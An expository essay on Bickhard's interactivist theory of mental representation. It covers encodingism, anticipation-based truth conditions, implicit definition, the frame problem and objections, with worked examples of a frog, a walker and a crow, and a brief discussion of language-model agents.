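# Interactivist representation: content as the anticipation of interaction outcomes

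## The problem of representation and the origin of interactivism

Interactivism is a theory of mental representation. It tries to explain how a state inside a person, an animal or perhaps a machine can be about something in its surroundings. Mark Bickhard, a philosopher and theoretical psychologist at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania, has worked on it since the early 1970s. He holds that an organism represents its surroundings by anticipating the outcomes of its possible interactions with them. On this view, a frog that is ready to flick its tongue to the left and eat already has a primitive representation of its situation, and the representation is false if a flick to the left would bring no food. Most other theories start with an inner state that corresponds to something outside the organism, and then ask how the organism uses that state.

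### What a theory of representation has to explain

Someone walking down a path at dusk sees a coil of rope, takes it for a snake and jumps back. The walker's mental state is about the thing on the path, a property philosophers call aboutness or intentionality. It also represents that thing as a snake rather than, say, a garden hose. This is the representation's content, and it determines the conditions under which the representation is true. The walker is wrong because the thing on the path would have to be a snake for the representation to be true, and it is a rope. In *Representational Content in Humans and Machines* (1993), Bickhard describes content as whatever makes a representation of a dog a representation of a dog, rather than of something else or of nothing at all.

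Misrepresentation is difficult to explain. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, illustrates this with a toy theory on which a state means whatever causes it, though nobody has ever held this theory. Snakes cause the walker's state, but so do ropes in bad light. The state would then mean "a snake, or a rope in bad light", and a walker who took a rope for a snake would have made no mistake. Any theory that bases content on a connection loose enough for ropes to produce the snake state has the same problem, so it needs something further to separate the causes that belong to the content from those that do not.

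Martínez lists some other requirements that philosophers broadly agree on. Representation runs one way, so the thing on the path does not represent the walker's state just because that state represents it. People can represent things that do not exist, such as tree spirits. They can also represent things at a distance, so a good theory should let the walker's state be about the path and not only about the pattern of light in the eye. And a representation has to be one for somebody or something. A forester can read a tree's age from its rings, but nothing in the tree reads them, so it is somewhat odd to call the rings a representation that the tree has.

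Bickhard adds to that list the demand that a theory of representation allow an organism to detect its own errors. When the walker comes back with a stick and prods the coil, and it lies there, the walker discovers the mistake without help from anyone who could see both the rope and the inside of the walker's head. Bickhard, in *Interactivism*, calls this system-detectable error, and he argues that a theory which makes it impossible must be false, because animals do learn from their mistakes. The demand responds to an old sceptical argument that nobody can check a representation against the world, because that would require stepping outside one's own representations to compare them with the world as it is. Bickhard takes the fact of learning to show that this argument is wrong somewhere. The walker's case suggests where, since prodding the coil only requires comparing the expected result with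 the actual one. A critic might still say that error detection is a matter for a theory of learning, and that a theory of representation need only explain how a state can be false. Much of the disagreement between Bickhard and his opponents goes back to this point.

### Encodingism

Bickhard opposes what he calls encodingism, the assumption that all representation consists, at bottom, of stand-ins that correspond to things. His usual example is Morse code, in which three dots stand in for the letter S so that it can be sent along a telegraph wire. The dots represent S only to people who already know the letter, the dots and the rule that pairs them. The code changes the form of a representation but takes its content from one that people already have. X can be defined by Y and Y by Z, but the chain has to stop somewhere. An element at the lowest level has no other representation to take content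 from, so it could only stand in for itself, which gives it no content. Bickhard thinks the same problem arises for encodings that are not conventions. In *The interactivist model*, Bickhard (2009) gives the example of a neutrino count in a mine, which varies by natural law with fusion in the sun. Physicists can learn about the sun from the count because they already know about neutrinos, fusion and the link between them. He concludes that encodings exist and are often useful, but that some other kind of representation has to come first.

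The argument is hard to fault for codes that somebody defines. To cover natural correspondences as well, it needs the further premise that a correspondence supplies content only to someone who already knows of it. Defenders of teleosemantics, which Martínez calls by far the most popular research programme in the area, reject that premise. They hold that a state's biological function can settle what the state ought to correspond to, even if the animal knows nothing about it. Bickhard answers that the animal has no access to content of this sort and so cannot use it to discover a mistake. His reply has force only for someone who already accepts that a theory of representation must account for errors that the system itself can detect.

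### From coupled machines to anticipation

In the preface to *On the Nature of Representation* (Bickhard and Richie, 1983), Bickhard recalls that he had a non-encoding model before he saw how deep the problems with encodings were. He realized this through his work on language, which theorists normally treat as a code. After years of trying, he could not fit language, understood that way, into his model.

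Bickhard (2016), in *Vita*, lists a degree in mathematics, another in statistics and then, in 1973, a doctorate in human development from the University of Chicago, with a dissertation called *A Model of Developmental and Psychological Processes*. The mathematics shows. In a passage that Bickhard (2016), in *Inter- and En- activism*, reprints, the dissertation asks the reader to imagine two Moore machines. A Moore machine is an abstract device with a finite number of states; its present state fixes its output, and its present state together with the incoming input fixes its next state. Bickhard called one machine the system and the other its environment, and connected them so that each one's outputs are the other's inputs. If $s$ is the state of the system and $e$ the state of the environment, if $\lambda$ gives a machine's output and $\delta$ its next state, then

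$$s_{t+1} = \delta_S(s_t, \lambda_E(e_t)), \qquad e_{t+1} = \delta_E(e_t, \lambda_S(s_t)).$$

Bickhard then gave the system a starting state and a set of final states. In automata theory this makes it a recogniser, which "recognises", in a purely technical sense, every string of inputs that takes it from the starting state to one of the final states. The strings in a textbook recogniser have no connection to the world, but in the coupled arrangement the environment produces them by passing through a sequence of its own states. The set of recognisable strings therefore corresponds to the set of environmental sequences that could have produced any of them.

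Suppose the walker's system begins in a ready state, prods with the stick, and finishes in state A if movement comes back and in state B if none does. A live snake leads to A, and so does a lizard or a rope with a child tugging at the far end. State A therefore groups environments by how they respond to prodding, and nothing in the system describes what those environments have in common. The system's inputs also depend partly on its own outputs, since the snake might have stayed where it was without the prod. For this reason Bickhard thought "recognition" too passive a word. The same run can be read as detecting the state the environment was in at the start, or as bringing about the state it is in at the end, when the snake has gone and the path is clear. He also allowed recognisers to be combined, with the final state of one joined to the initial state of another, so that the first tests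 whether conditions are right for the second to begin, or creates those conditions.

Nothing in this arrangement can yet be false, because whichever state the system reaches only registers what has already happened. According to his own later account, Bickhard added the missing idea in 1980, the year his book *Cognition, Convention, and Communication* was published. A system can use the outcome of one interaction to indicate that a further interaction is now possible. This indication is an anticipation, which is true if the environment will support the interaction and false if it will not. If state B leads the walker to expect that stepping over the coil will go smoothly, the walker can be wrong and can find out by stepping. This idea turned Bickhard's theory of how systems sort their environments into a theory of representation.

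The next change was needed to account for timing. The theory of abstract machines specifies the order in which a machine passes through its states but not how long it spends in each, so a Moore machine slowed down a thousandfold is still the same machine. A walker, however, has to react quickly enough to avoid being bitten. Bickhard says the 1983 book moved from abstract machines to dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over time, because the older theory could not capture the essential properties of timing.

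Most of that book is a case study of the perceptual psychologist James Gibson, but it also contains an argument that encodings are dispensable in principle. Bickhard and Richie reason that an encoding inside a system has its effect by steering the system's processing down one path rather than another. A system with more finely divided states could already be in the state that leads down the right path, so it would not need the encoding. They concede that the number of states could quickly become enormous and that explicit encodings may be worth having for efficiency. The argument shows that a system can manage without separate symbols, but it leaves open whether the finely divided states work because they correspond to things outside the system, which an encodingist would claim.

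Bickhard explains that his early model, which was mostly about cognition, did not fit with the standard theories in neighbouring fields, so he had to either abandon it or extend it into those fields himself. The most important later addition here is an account of norms, developed from 1993 onwards. It is meant to explain why a failed anticipation is a failure for the system, and not just another event, by appealing to the way living things have to keep themselves going.

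The latest full statement of the theory is Bickhard's nearly 500-page book *The Whole Person* (2025). Lundh (2025), in *Book Review*, points out that the theory now has three parts where a simple correspondence theory has two. In the rope case, the representation is the walker's anticipation that the thing will strike if approached. The content is what would have to be true of the thing for that anticipation to be correct, and the represented is the thing itself, lying on the path. Without that content it would be a different anticipation, but whether it fits the thing on the path is a matter of fact, so the theory allows for error, which the toy causal theory did not.

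Interactivism takes its emphasis on action from the American pragmatists, above all Charles Sanders Peirce and John Dewey. Bickhard describes his account of how a child represents a toy block as basically that of the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget. Bickhard also agrees with Gibson that perceiving is an activity, and that what matters in it is what the surroundings allow one to do. But Gibson concluded that psychology needs no mental representations, while Bickhard took representation to be the anticipation of those possibilities for action.

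### World models, language-model agents and tool calls

Bickhard offered the 1993 paper as a framework for building machines with genuine representation, and a footnote in *Interactivism* extends the evolution of representation to robots. By 2006 there was enough work of this kind for a review, *Interactivism in artificial intelligence (AI) and intelligent robotics* (Stojanov, Trajkovski and Kulakov, 2006).

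More recent machines make the question harder to set aside. A world model is a learned component that predicts what will follow from a given action in a given state. A robot with a world model can use its current camera image and a possible movement to predict the next image before it moves. A language model is a network that has learned to predict the next piece of a text. A tool call is language-model output, in an agreed format, that a surrounding program carries out as a command, such as searching the web, opening a file or running code. The program then adds the result to the text from which the model continues. A language-model agent is a language model running in such a loop, issuing actions and receiving their results as further input.

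Such an agent looks much like the 1973 diagram. Its outputs change something outside it, and what comes back alters what it does next, unlike a program that only labels photographs. A world model also seems to include what was added in 1980, since it predicts the outcome of an action open to the system, and the actual outcome can contradict the prediction. But a thermostat and a room also act on each other, and few people would say the thermostat has beliefs. A predicted image might be useful only to the engineer who inspects it and have no effect on what the robot does. It isn't obvious that anything inside a language-model agent indicates, before a tool call, what the result should be, and the agent may just continue from whatever text arrives.

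Bickhard's requirements are stricter than the diagram suggests. In the abstract of a 2021 paper, listed on PhilPeople, he says that artificial minds are possible, but not with current technology, and that they would in effect require the creation of artificial life. Agents that call tools came into wide use after he wrote this, so his remark about technology may be out of date. The requirement of artificial life is unaffected, because it comes from his account of norms rather than an estimate of what engineers can build. Someone who accepts his account of anticipation but rejects his account of norms could reach the opposite verdict about the same robot.

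## How an indication of a possible interaction can be true or false

An animal that can do more than one thing must choose what to do next. In *The Emergence of Representation in Autonomous Embodied Agents*, Bickhard calls this the problem of action selection and holds that artificial agents face it as much as natural ones. His account of truth and falsity starts from what an organism needs internally to solve this problem.

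### From triggering to choosing

A bacterium can select its next action very simply. In sugary water it keeps swimming while the sugar concentration is rising, and if the concentration is falling it stops and tumbles before swimming again. Each condition triggers only one action, so the bacterium never has to choose between two. Bickhard takes this example from the psychologist Donald Campbell.

Bickhard imagines a frog with two flies and a worm within reach of its tongue, while the shadow of a hawk overhead gives it a reason to jump into the water. The situation can't simply trigger the frog's response, because it allows four different interactions. Bickhard makes the same point about walking in *Function, Anticipation, Representation*, since an animal can generally set off in many directions from where it stands. The frog therefore needs indications, which are states that mark the available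 interactions, and a process that selects one of those interactions based on hunger or danger. Marking an interaction has to be different from starting it, because if the frog could mark the worm only by lunging at it, it would have nothing left to choose.

A sceptic could answer that the frog might differ from a bacterium only in scale. If it had a fixed action for every combination of circumstances, it would behave sensibly without marking any interaction as available. Four interactions, each available or not, make 16 combinations, or 32 if the frog acts differently when hungry. Twenty interactions make more than a million, whereas a frog that marks each one separately needs only twenty marks and a rule for choosing among them. This is a strong practical reason for having indications, but it does not prove that a frog needs them. Bickhard and Richie's argument that finely divided states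 can replace explicit encodings would also apply to separate indications.

Bickhard can concede the point, because on his view even a triggered action can be wrong. In *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation*, he says that triggering an action already presupposes that it suits present conditions. He later called this "minimal representing". A bacterium that swims is right or wrong only about swimming, but a frog with separate indications can also be right or wrong about things it does not do. When it flicks its tongue at one fly, it has also indicated possible interactions with the other fly, the worm and the water, and it may be wrong about any of them.

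### What an indication consists of

The frog chooses to flick its tongue because of the outcome it expects, so an indication has to mark an expected outcome as well as an interaction. Bickhard, in *Interaction and Representation*, builds both parts out of pointers. In computing, a pointer is a stored address that a program uses to find something, and it contains no description of that thing. In the frog, one pointer would lead to whatever part of the nervous system runs a flick to the left, and another to the internal state the frog enters when it has swallowed something. The first pointer picks out a type of interaction and leaves the details to be worked out as the flick proceeds. Bickhard offers pointers as one mechanism that would work, and he warns that computers are in some ways a misleading model.

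Suppose the frog has marked a flick to the left, with swallowing as its outcome. It is now set to treat the pond as one of those places where a flick to the left ends in swallowing. Bickhard calls this a "dynamic predication". Predication is what the sentence "this pond is frozen" does when it ascribes a property to the pond. The frog has no sentence, but its state still divides possible ponds into those where the flick would end in swallowing and those where it would not. Let $i$ be the interaction, $O$ the set of internal states that the indication marks as its outcome, and $e$ the present state of the environment. If $\mathrm{out}(i,e)$ is the internal state in which the system would end up after running $i$ from $e$, then

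$$(i, O)\ \text{is true in}\ e \iff \mathrm{out}(i,e) \in O.$$

An interaction that never finishes, perhaps because the system gets stuck in a loop, has no final state, so an indication of it is false.

This condition doesn't require the frog to flick its tongue. If the frog jumps into the water instead, its indication about the worm is still true or false, just as a "thin ice" sign is right or wrong about a lake that nobody crosses. Flicking gives the frog a chance to find out which. If the flick ends in a state other than the one indicated, the indication was already false, and the frog has now falsified it for itself, which makes this a system-detectable error.

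The condition assumes that there is a fact about how an untried interaction would have gone. With a real frog this may be unclear, since the fly might have moved or the frog's aim might have been off. This is less of a problem when an indication allows for several outcomes, but some indications of untried interactions may still have no definite truth value. Ordinary claims about what would have happened have the same problem.

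A true indication can also lead to a bad choice. The frog may flick its tongue, swallow a fly as indicated, and still be hungry. Bickhard calls this an instrumental error. The interaction produced the indicated outcome, but that outcome did not satisfy the goal for which the system chose the interaction.

### Branches, conditions and chains

A frog's indications for two flies, a worm and a pond are much simpler than what a person knows about a kitchen. Bickhard thinks the same kind of state can account for both, because indications branch, depend on conditions and link into chains. The frog's indications already branch, since one situation gives it several at once.

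Indications are conditional because the frog should not indicate a tongue flick to the left in every pond. It does so when an earlier interaction has ended in a suitable internal state. This interaction may be just light falling on the eye, which Bickhard treats as the limiting case of an interaction, where the system produces no output. Its outcome differentiates one type of pond from another without describing either. Even when no fly is around, the frog is ready to indicate the flick if its eye produces that outcome.

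When one interaction brings about the conditions for another, indications form a chain. Bickhard says he can get a drink from the refrigerator but has to open the door first. While the door is shut, he cannot take the drink, but he is already set to expect that opening the door will make it possible. A system with such a chain can be right about the next interaction and wrong about a later one, as when the door opens but the shelf is empty.

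In a complex animal these indications form a large web, which Bickhard calls situation knowledge. What an outcome indicates can depend on the rest of the web. In the 1993 paper, the sight of a glass indicates both drinking from it and throwing it. Once a person has emptied the glass, the sight of it would no longer indicate drinking, though the glass might look much the same from across the room.

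The web needs constant revision because the animal acts, other things happen around it, and time passes. Bickhard calls the process of creating, maintaining and updating the web apperception. Without apperception, a walker who saw a clear path at noon might still be ready to walk down it at dusk. If a snake has crawled onto the path in the meantime, the indication has become false even though the walker has not changed.

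However, apperception does not need fresh contact with everything. Bickhard notes that people far from home assume they could still reach their living room, perhaps by plane, taxi and train, unless they hear otherwise. Patterns that persist through so many changes are also his starting point for explaining how people represent objects. In that paper he describes what apperception has to achieve, and he refers to his earlier books for more on the processes. The task is demanding because an event such as opening a door changes only a few of a person's possibilities, and the person has to revise the right ones without checking them all.

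### Two machines on a path

The coupled Moore machines in Bickhard's dissertation are enough to show how true and false indications arise. The walker at dusk prodded a coil on the path, finishing in state A if something moved and in state B if nothing did. Suppose B indicates two further interactions, stepping over the coil and walking round it on the verge, while A indicates only walking round. Every indicated interaction has the same expected outcome, an internal state called Past, which the system enters when it gets by without trouble. If it runs into trouble, such as a bite or a bog, it enters a state called Stopped. The system steps over the coil if it has marked that as available, and otherwise walks round.

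The other machine, the environment, can start in any of four states:

- a rope with firm ground beside it;
- a rope with a bog beside it;
- a snake too cold to react to a prod, though not too cold to bite, with firm ground beside it;
- a lively snake, also with firm ground beside it.

All four look the same in the dusk. Each machine responds to the other's output from one tick earlier, so the system receives the result of an action two ticks after it acts. With the cold snake, the system passes through the states Prod, Feel, B, Step, Mid-step and Stopped. Feel and Mid-step are waiting states, in which the system outputs nothing.

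The table lists every indication the system sets up after prodding. The actual next state is the state that follows when the interaction ends. If the system does not try an interaction, the actual next state is the one it would have reached by trying.

| Environment at the start | State after prodding | Indicated output | Anticipated next state | Actual next state | Tried? | Indication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
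| Rope, firm verge | B | step over | Past | Past | yes | true |
| Rope, firm verge | B | walk round | Past | Past | no | true |
| Rope, boggy verge | B | step over | Past | Past | yes | true |
| Rope, boggy verge | B | walk round | Past | Stopped | no | **false** |
| Cold snake, firm verge | B | step over | Past | Stopped | yes | **false** |
| Cold snake, firm verge | B | walk round | Past | Past | no | true |
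| Lively snake, firm verge | A | walk round | Past | Past | yes | true |

State B registers only that the cold snake stayed still. The mistake is in the indication B sets up, which is that stepping over the snake will end in Past.

With either rope, the system goes through the same sequence of internal states and arrives at Past. Yet it had a false indication only on the path with the boggy verge. Nobody could find this difference by examining the system alone, because it lies in the ground beside the path. The system does not find it either, since it never tries the verge.

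The link from B to stepping over also amounts to a general claim, that coils which stay still when prodded are safe to step over. The cold snake is a counterexample, which shows that the link is unreliable but not that the indication was false on the evenings when the coil was a rope.

So far, the anticipated states may have no effect on what the system does. If the pointers to Past were removed, and B were wired directly to stepping and A directly to walking round, the system would behave the same way on all four paths. Bickhard admits that very little follows from success or failure in a minimal system. He counts this as an advantage, since evolution is more likely to start with something trivial and build on it. The pointers begin to matter if the system cancels an indication whenever it ends up in a state other than the anticipated one. After one bite, it would then walk round any coil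 that stayed still. A cruder rule, "drop whatever led to Stopped", would work as well here. Comparing the anticipated state with the actual one is more useful in a system where the same state is normal after one interaction and a sign of trouble after another.

### Whether anticipation already presupposes representation

Bickhard needs a kind of anticipation that can itself constitute a representation without drawing on an earlier one. Weather forecasters anticipate rain differently, by running a model of the atmosphere. Their forecast is about tomorrow's weather because the model is already about the atmosphere. The walker could likewise reason that the evening is cold and that cold snakes are sluggish, so a coil that ignores a prod may still be a snake. People do anticipate in this way, but a theory that used such forecasts to explain representation would be circular, because the forecasts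 already depend on representations.

An obvious objection is that anticipation already requires representation, since to anticipate swallowing a fly, the frog would have to represent the fly, or at least the swallowing. Bickhard accepts that this circularity would be fatal if the indicated outcomes were states of the environment, which the frog would have to represent, but he replies that they are states of the frog. A system can point to one of its own possible states without representing it, and it can use another pointer to link that state to the interaction that might lead there. It can then select an interaction by the state it is linked to. Whether the system enters that state is a further fact about it, which can affect what it does next.

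Setting up the indication does not require a representation of a fly either. The state of the frog's visual system that sets up the pointers only has to tend to occur when flies are nearby. The frog needs to be sensitive to flies only in the way a thermostat is sensitive to heat.

In the running machine, a pointer works by taking the process to a certain state, much as railway points send a train down one track without describing where the track leads. An engineer may well read the pointer as a representation, since it contains an address and an address is about a place, and one could object that this makes Bickhard's account circular. The walker's machine supports Bickhard, because a complete description of it needs only states, links and transitions, yet two of its indications are false by the condition given earlier. The objection therefore fails against the mechanism.

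Such anticipations are about the path, though a critic might say they are only about the machine. Whether stepping leads to Past depends on what is lying there, as the rope and the cold snake show. If an interaction ended in the same state whatever the surroundings, an indication of it would be true everywhere and would not be about any particular place. The outcome of stepping over the coil depends on what the coil is, so an indication of it is about the path, though exactly what it represents is a question about content.

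The objection is stronger against the word "false" than against the mechanism. In the cold snake's case, the system has a pointer to Past but enters Stopped. Calling this mismatch an error assumes that the pointer marked what was supposed to happen. The same pointer might have been just a record of how stepping went last time. It works as an anticipation because the system uses it to select stepping. Bickhard grants that "indication" and "anticipation" are normative terms, which a theory of representation must explain rather than assume. He explains them by the function indications have in selecting interactions, and he thinks such functions exist only in systems that have to keep themselves going.

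## How content is fixed by implicit definition

The walker's readiness to step over the coil is about the path, but that doesn't settle what properties it represents the path as having. To explain this, Bickhard borrows the idea of implicit definition from geometry, where it became prominent at the end of the nineteenth century.

### Definition without description

Euclid tried to describe points and lines before reasoning about them. In 1899 the German mathematician David Hilbert left the descriptions out. He listed axioms, such as that any two points determine a line, and counted as points and lines any things that stand in the relations the axioms require. *Implicit Definition as Unifying Logic of Mental Representation* (Kuyumcuoğlu Tütüncüoğlu, 2023) recounts Hilbert's dispute with the logician Gottlob Frege, who held that a proper definition of "point" must settle whether his pocket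 watch is one. Hilbert's axioms can't settle that for a watch taken by itself. Hilbert replied that only the whole system of axioms gives a definition.

An implicit definition, then, fixes a class as whatever satisfies certain conditions, without naming or describing its members. The axioms for a group, a basic structure in algebra, are a short example. A group is a set with an operation $*$ that combines any two members into a member, and it satisfies three conditions:

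- $(a*b)*c = a*(b*c)$ for all members $a$, $b$ and $c$;
- some member $u$ changes nothing, so that $u*a = a*u = a$ for every $a$;
- every $a$ has a partner $a'$ that undoes it, so that $a*a' = a'*a = u$.

The whole numbers, positive and negative, form a group under addition, with 0 as $u$. The four quarter turns of a square also form a group, if $a*b$ means making one turn and then the other. The positive whole numbers don't, because adding a positive number can't undo the addition of 3. The axioms don't refer to numbers or squares, so anything with the right structure satisfies them. A further axiom would narrow the class. Requiring $a*b = b*a$, for instance, excludes the rotations of a cube, where the order of two turns can matter. Bickhard points out that finding what satisfies an implicit definition takes mathematical discovery. Mathematicians took decades and thousands of pages to classify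 just the finite simple groups, from which all finite groups are built.

An explicit definition, by contrast, gives a phrase that can replace the defined word, as "unmarried man" can replace "bachelor". Bickhard stresses in *Interactive Knowing* that Hilbert's axioms supply no such phrase for "line". This matters to him because an explicit definition, like an encoding, borrows its content from something that already has it. Implicit definition seems to offer a way to end this chain of borrowing.

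### Contact and content

An animal has no axioms, but its interactions can also fix a class without describing it. Suppose an interaction $i$ always ends in one of two internal states, A or B. With $\mathrm{out}(i,e)$ again standing for the state in which $i$ would end in environment $e$, the interaction sorts environments into two types:

$$[A] = \{e : \mathrm{out}(i,e) = A\}, \qquad [B] = \{e : \mathrm{out}(i,e) = B\}.$$

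A system that ends in state A has differentiated its environment from environments of type B. But A doesn't describe the environment and can't be false of it, just as the walker's state after prodding doesn't and can't. Bickhard takes the same view of a neural network trained to classify pictures. Training affects which pictures the network groups together, but the network's output still only differentiates them.

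Content arises when the system uses A to indicate something further, for example that another interaction $j$ would now end in state O. This indication presupposes the conditions that must hold for $j$ to end in O, and Bickhard identifies the content with those conditions.

Bickhard therefore distinguishes contact from content. Contact is what the system is causally sensitive to through interactions that have already run. Content is what the system's indications presuppose about interactions that could come next. When a frog sees a fly, its contact is with the fly, but its content is that flicking its tongue would end in eating. Bickhard says the frog has no content about the fly. Similarly, an animal might keep track of a predator behind a rock while representing only its own escape routes. Theories that take a state to represent whatever it reliably responds to don't make this distinction.

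Definitions belong to logic and representations are states of living things, so comparing the two might seem a category mistake. Kuyumcuoğlu Tütüncüoğlu answers this objection by saying that fixing a class is one aspect of what a representation is. That seems right, but the comparison is loose in another way, because Hilbert's axioms define several terms at once through their relations to each other, while a single indication fixes a single class. An animal's situation knowledge, which is a web of linked indications, is closer to a system of axioms than any one indication is.

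### Eight shells and two tests

Imagine a crow that finds shells on a beach and can break them by dropping them on rocks. Each shell is large or small, contains a whelk or wet sand, and is intact or cracked, so there are eight kinds.

The crow has two tests, neither of which alters the shell. Lifting ends in internal state A if the shell feels heavy and in B if it feels light. Wet sand weighs more than a whelk, so only the small shells with a whelk feel light. Tapping ends in state C if the shell clicks sharply and in D if it sounds dull, as cracked shells do. The crow can then drop the shell. Dropping ends in a state called Fed if the shell breaks and contains a whelk. All the shells break except the small uncracked ones.

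| Size | Contents | Shell | State after lifting | State after tapping | Would dropping end in Fed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | whelk | sound | A | C | yes |
| Large | whelk | cracked | A | D | yes |
| Large | sand | sound | A | C | no |
| Large | sand | cracked | A | D | no |
| Small | whelk | sound | B | C | no |
| Small | whelk | cracked | B | D | yes |
| Small | sand | sound | A | C | no |
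| Small | sand | cracked | A | D | no |

Together the tests define four classes. A with C covers three kinds of shell, which are all the sound ones except the small one with a whelk. A with D covers the same three kinds when cracked. B with C occurs only with a small shell containing a whelk when the shell is sound, and B with D only when it is cracked. The crow doesn't need a word for the first class, which has no name in English.

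Suppose that A with C leads the crow to indicate that dropping the shell would end in Fed. This indication presupposes that the shell belongs to the set

$$K = \{e : \mathrm{out}(\text{drop},e) = \text{Fed}\},$$

which contains the three kinds marked "yes". In words, the shell must contain a whelk and be either large or cracked. The class defined by A with C also contains three kinds, but the two sets share only one, the large sound shell with a whelk. With that shell the indication is true. With the two sand-filled shells it is false, and if the crow drops one it will find that out.

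If B with D led to the same indication, the contact would be different but the content would be the same. The indication would always be true, because B with D occurs only with one of the kinds in $K$. The content can also change while the contact stays the same. If A with C led the crow to indicate that lifting the shell again would end in A, the indication would presuppose only that the shell is one of the six heavy kinds.

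B with D picks out exactly one kind of shell, but it has no content until the crow uses it to set up an indication. Bickhard makes a similar point about words, arguing that a process does not represent a particular thing just by singling it out.

### Unbounded content and the frame problem

The crow's content is easy to spell out here only because the example allows eight kinds of shell. On a real beach, dropping ends in Fed only if there is rock below, the whelk hasn't rotted and no gull snatches it first. The gull might not matter if it is injured, unless it has a mate nearby, and nobody could finish listing such conditions. Bickhard calls the content unbounded, meaning that nothing limits in advance which environments would support the interaction or which of their properties would matter. He doesn't claim that there are infinitely many conditions, because their number depends on the vocabulary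 used to list them. The crow stores a link from A with C to dropping and Fed, not a list of conditions, and the beach either supports that indication or doesn't.

Bickhard thinks that attempts to write such a list produce the frame problem, which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A robot that reasons from explicit descriptions has to work out what each of its actions changes and what stays the same. Moving a book changes its location but not its colour, unless the book passes through a shower of paint. Even then, the colour stays the same if somebody holds an umbrella over the book. Logicians have since found compact ways to state that things stay the same unless an action changes them. The wider problem is how a system could pick out the relevant exceptions without checking them all.

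Bickhard argued in *Why Children Don't have to Solve the Frame Problems* (2001) that this problem arises only for encodings. An encoding represents only what it explicitly corresponds to, so a system built from encodings needs a separate element for every condition, and the conditions are endless. Children could never learn them all, but he says they don't have to, because their anticipations presuppose the conditions without listing them. He notes that nobody could list all the circumstances a person would take as insulting, though people respond to such circumstances all the time.

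This explains how a finite animal can have content that depends on endlessly many conditions. It explains less well how the animal keeps up with change. Bickhard grants in a note that the links between interactions are explicit and only the environmental conditions are implicit. Suppose a hungry gull lands beside the crow. The indication that dropping will end in Fed presupposed that no gull would interfere, so it may now be false, but that alone doesn't make the crow withdraw it. The crow needs a further link from the sight of the gull to the withdrawal, and others for a rising tide or soft ground. One internal state could cover many kinds of threat, which would reduce the number of links, but the crow would still have to revise the right ones, which is much like the original problem.

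*Interactively converging on context-sensitive representations* also traces the original frame problem to the use of representations, but it keeps internal representations of the outside world. It proposes that a system create them afresh to suit the context, drawing on working memory, long-term memory and current input. In *Updating the Frame Problem*, Miracchi likewise gives computational representations an important role and is optimistic that people will build artificial agents that can solve the problem. If either proposal works, Bickhard is wrong to consider explicit representation a dead end.

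### Whether such content is too coarse

Many different environments can satisfy one implicit definition. Bickhard himself says that tossed BBs (air-gun pellets) would support the frog's indication as well as flies do. A critic could object that a frog that swallows a pellet has mistaken it for a fly, and that a theory on which this is not a mistake gives the frog the wrong content.

Under this theory, whether the frog misrepresents a pellet depends on the outcome it indicates. A pellet satisfies an indication of swallowing, but not one of a later state that only food can produce. Kuyumcuoğlu Tütüncüoğlu puts flies and pebbles in the same class for the frog, but allows that the frog can still misrepresent, because it succeeds only if it gets fed. It is not obvious that the frog's content should be finer than this, since there is little reason to credit it with the concept of a fly if it would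 treat a pellet and a fly alike in everything it does.

Kuyumcuoğlu Tütüncüoğlu suggests that for animals that make finer distinctions, further conditions narrow the class, as further axioms do in mathematics. The crow could come to make finer distinctions in two ways. If it learned to smell the difference between whelks and sand, its contact would improve and it would stop indicating a meal from sand-filled shells, but the content of the indication would still be $K$. To narrow the content, the crow has to indicate more. If it indicates both that dropping would end in Fed and that lifting again would end in B, both indications can be true only of a small cracked shell with a whelk.

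The reply does not cover differences that affect none of the interactions open to the system. Suppose somebody secretly replaces a child's toy block with an exact duplicate. Everything the child anticipates doing with the old block will work with the new one, but the child falsely believes it is the same block. Kuyumcuoğlu Tütüncüoğlu treats reference to a particular thing as a later achievement that requires criteria for telling individuals apart and recognising them again. This covers a child who sees the swap or could discover it by asking. If no interaction could reveal the swap, a defender of the theory must either deny that the child's belief is false or find a further source of content. The same difficulty is more pressing for abstract and distant things.

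### Beth's theorem

Another objection comes from logic. The Dutch logician Evert Beth proved that in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", whatever a theory defines implicitly also has an explicit definition. Suppose a theory $T$ uses a predicate $P$ along with some other vocabulary. In Beth's sense, $T$ implicitly defines $P$ if it leaves only one possibility for which things are $P$, once the domain and the meaning of the other vocabulary are settled. There is then a formula $\varphi$, written in the other vocabulary alone, such that

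$$T \vdash \forall x\,(P(x) \leftrightarrow \varphi(x)).$$

If implicit content always has an explicit equivalent, the contrast on which Bickhard relies might seem to disappear.

Bickhard replies that the theorem doesn't hold for every combination of logic and class of structures. It fails, for example, when only finite structures are considered. Even where it holds, he adds, the two definitions only pick out the same things.

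Kuyumcuoğlu Tütüncüoğlu draws a distinction from the literature on Hilbert that offers a better reply. A strict implicit definition fixes a single term uniquely, as "a perfect number smaller than ten" fixes the number 6. Beth's theorem concerns definitions of that kind. Hilbert's axioms give structural definitions, which can leave several possibilities open. The group axioms, for example, don't determine the operation even for a given set of four members. The members could combine like the quarter turns of a square, or like the four movements that fit an oblong back onto its own outline, where repeating any movement restores the starting position. The axioms therefore don't meet the condition for Beth's theorem, so the theorem supplies no explicit definition of the operation.

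That reply doesn't apply to the crow, however. Once it is settled how each interaction would go, there is only one set $K$, and in the example it has a simple explicit definition: the shell contains a whelk and is large or cracked. But this damages Bickhard's account only if the crow needs that definition, and the definition can exist without the crow having it. Even on a real beach, where the list of conditions is endless, an observer can describe the content as "whatever would make dropping end in Fed", which identifies the conditions by their effect without listing them. The objection therefore doesn't refute the account, but it does correct the reading that "implicit" content is content nobody could state. The word describes how the crow has its content.

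### Presupposing without representing

Dropping a shell also requires gravity, but it would be strange to say that the crow represents gravity. Bickhard says that the circulation of the blood presupposes a heart that pumps, and he uses such dependencies to explain what it is for an organ to have a function, but nobody thinks that circulation represents the heart. Since some presuppositions are not content, the theory has to explain which ones are.

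Some philosophers would say that none of the conditions for a behaviour's success need be part of any content. Neumann (2023, *The hard problem of content and why we should solve it*) describes Herbert, a robot that took empty soda cans from offices, as proof that complex behaviour is possible without any inner representation of the world. Herbert could succeed only if a can was light enough to lift, but this might just be a fact about when its behaviour works. Neumann connects such robots with the philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who hold that much of what people do involves no content either.

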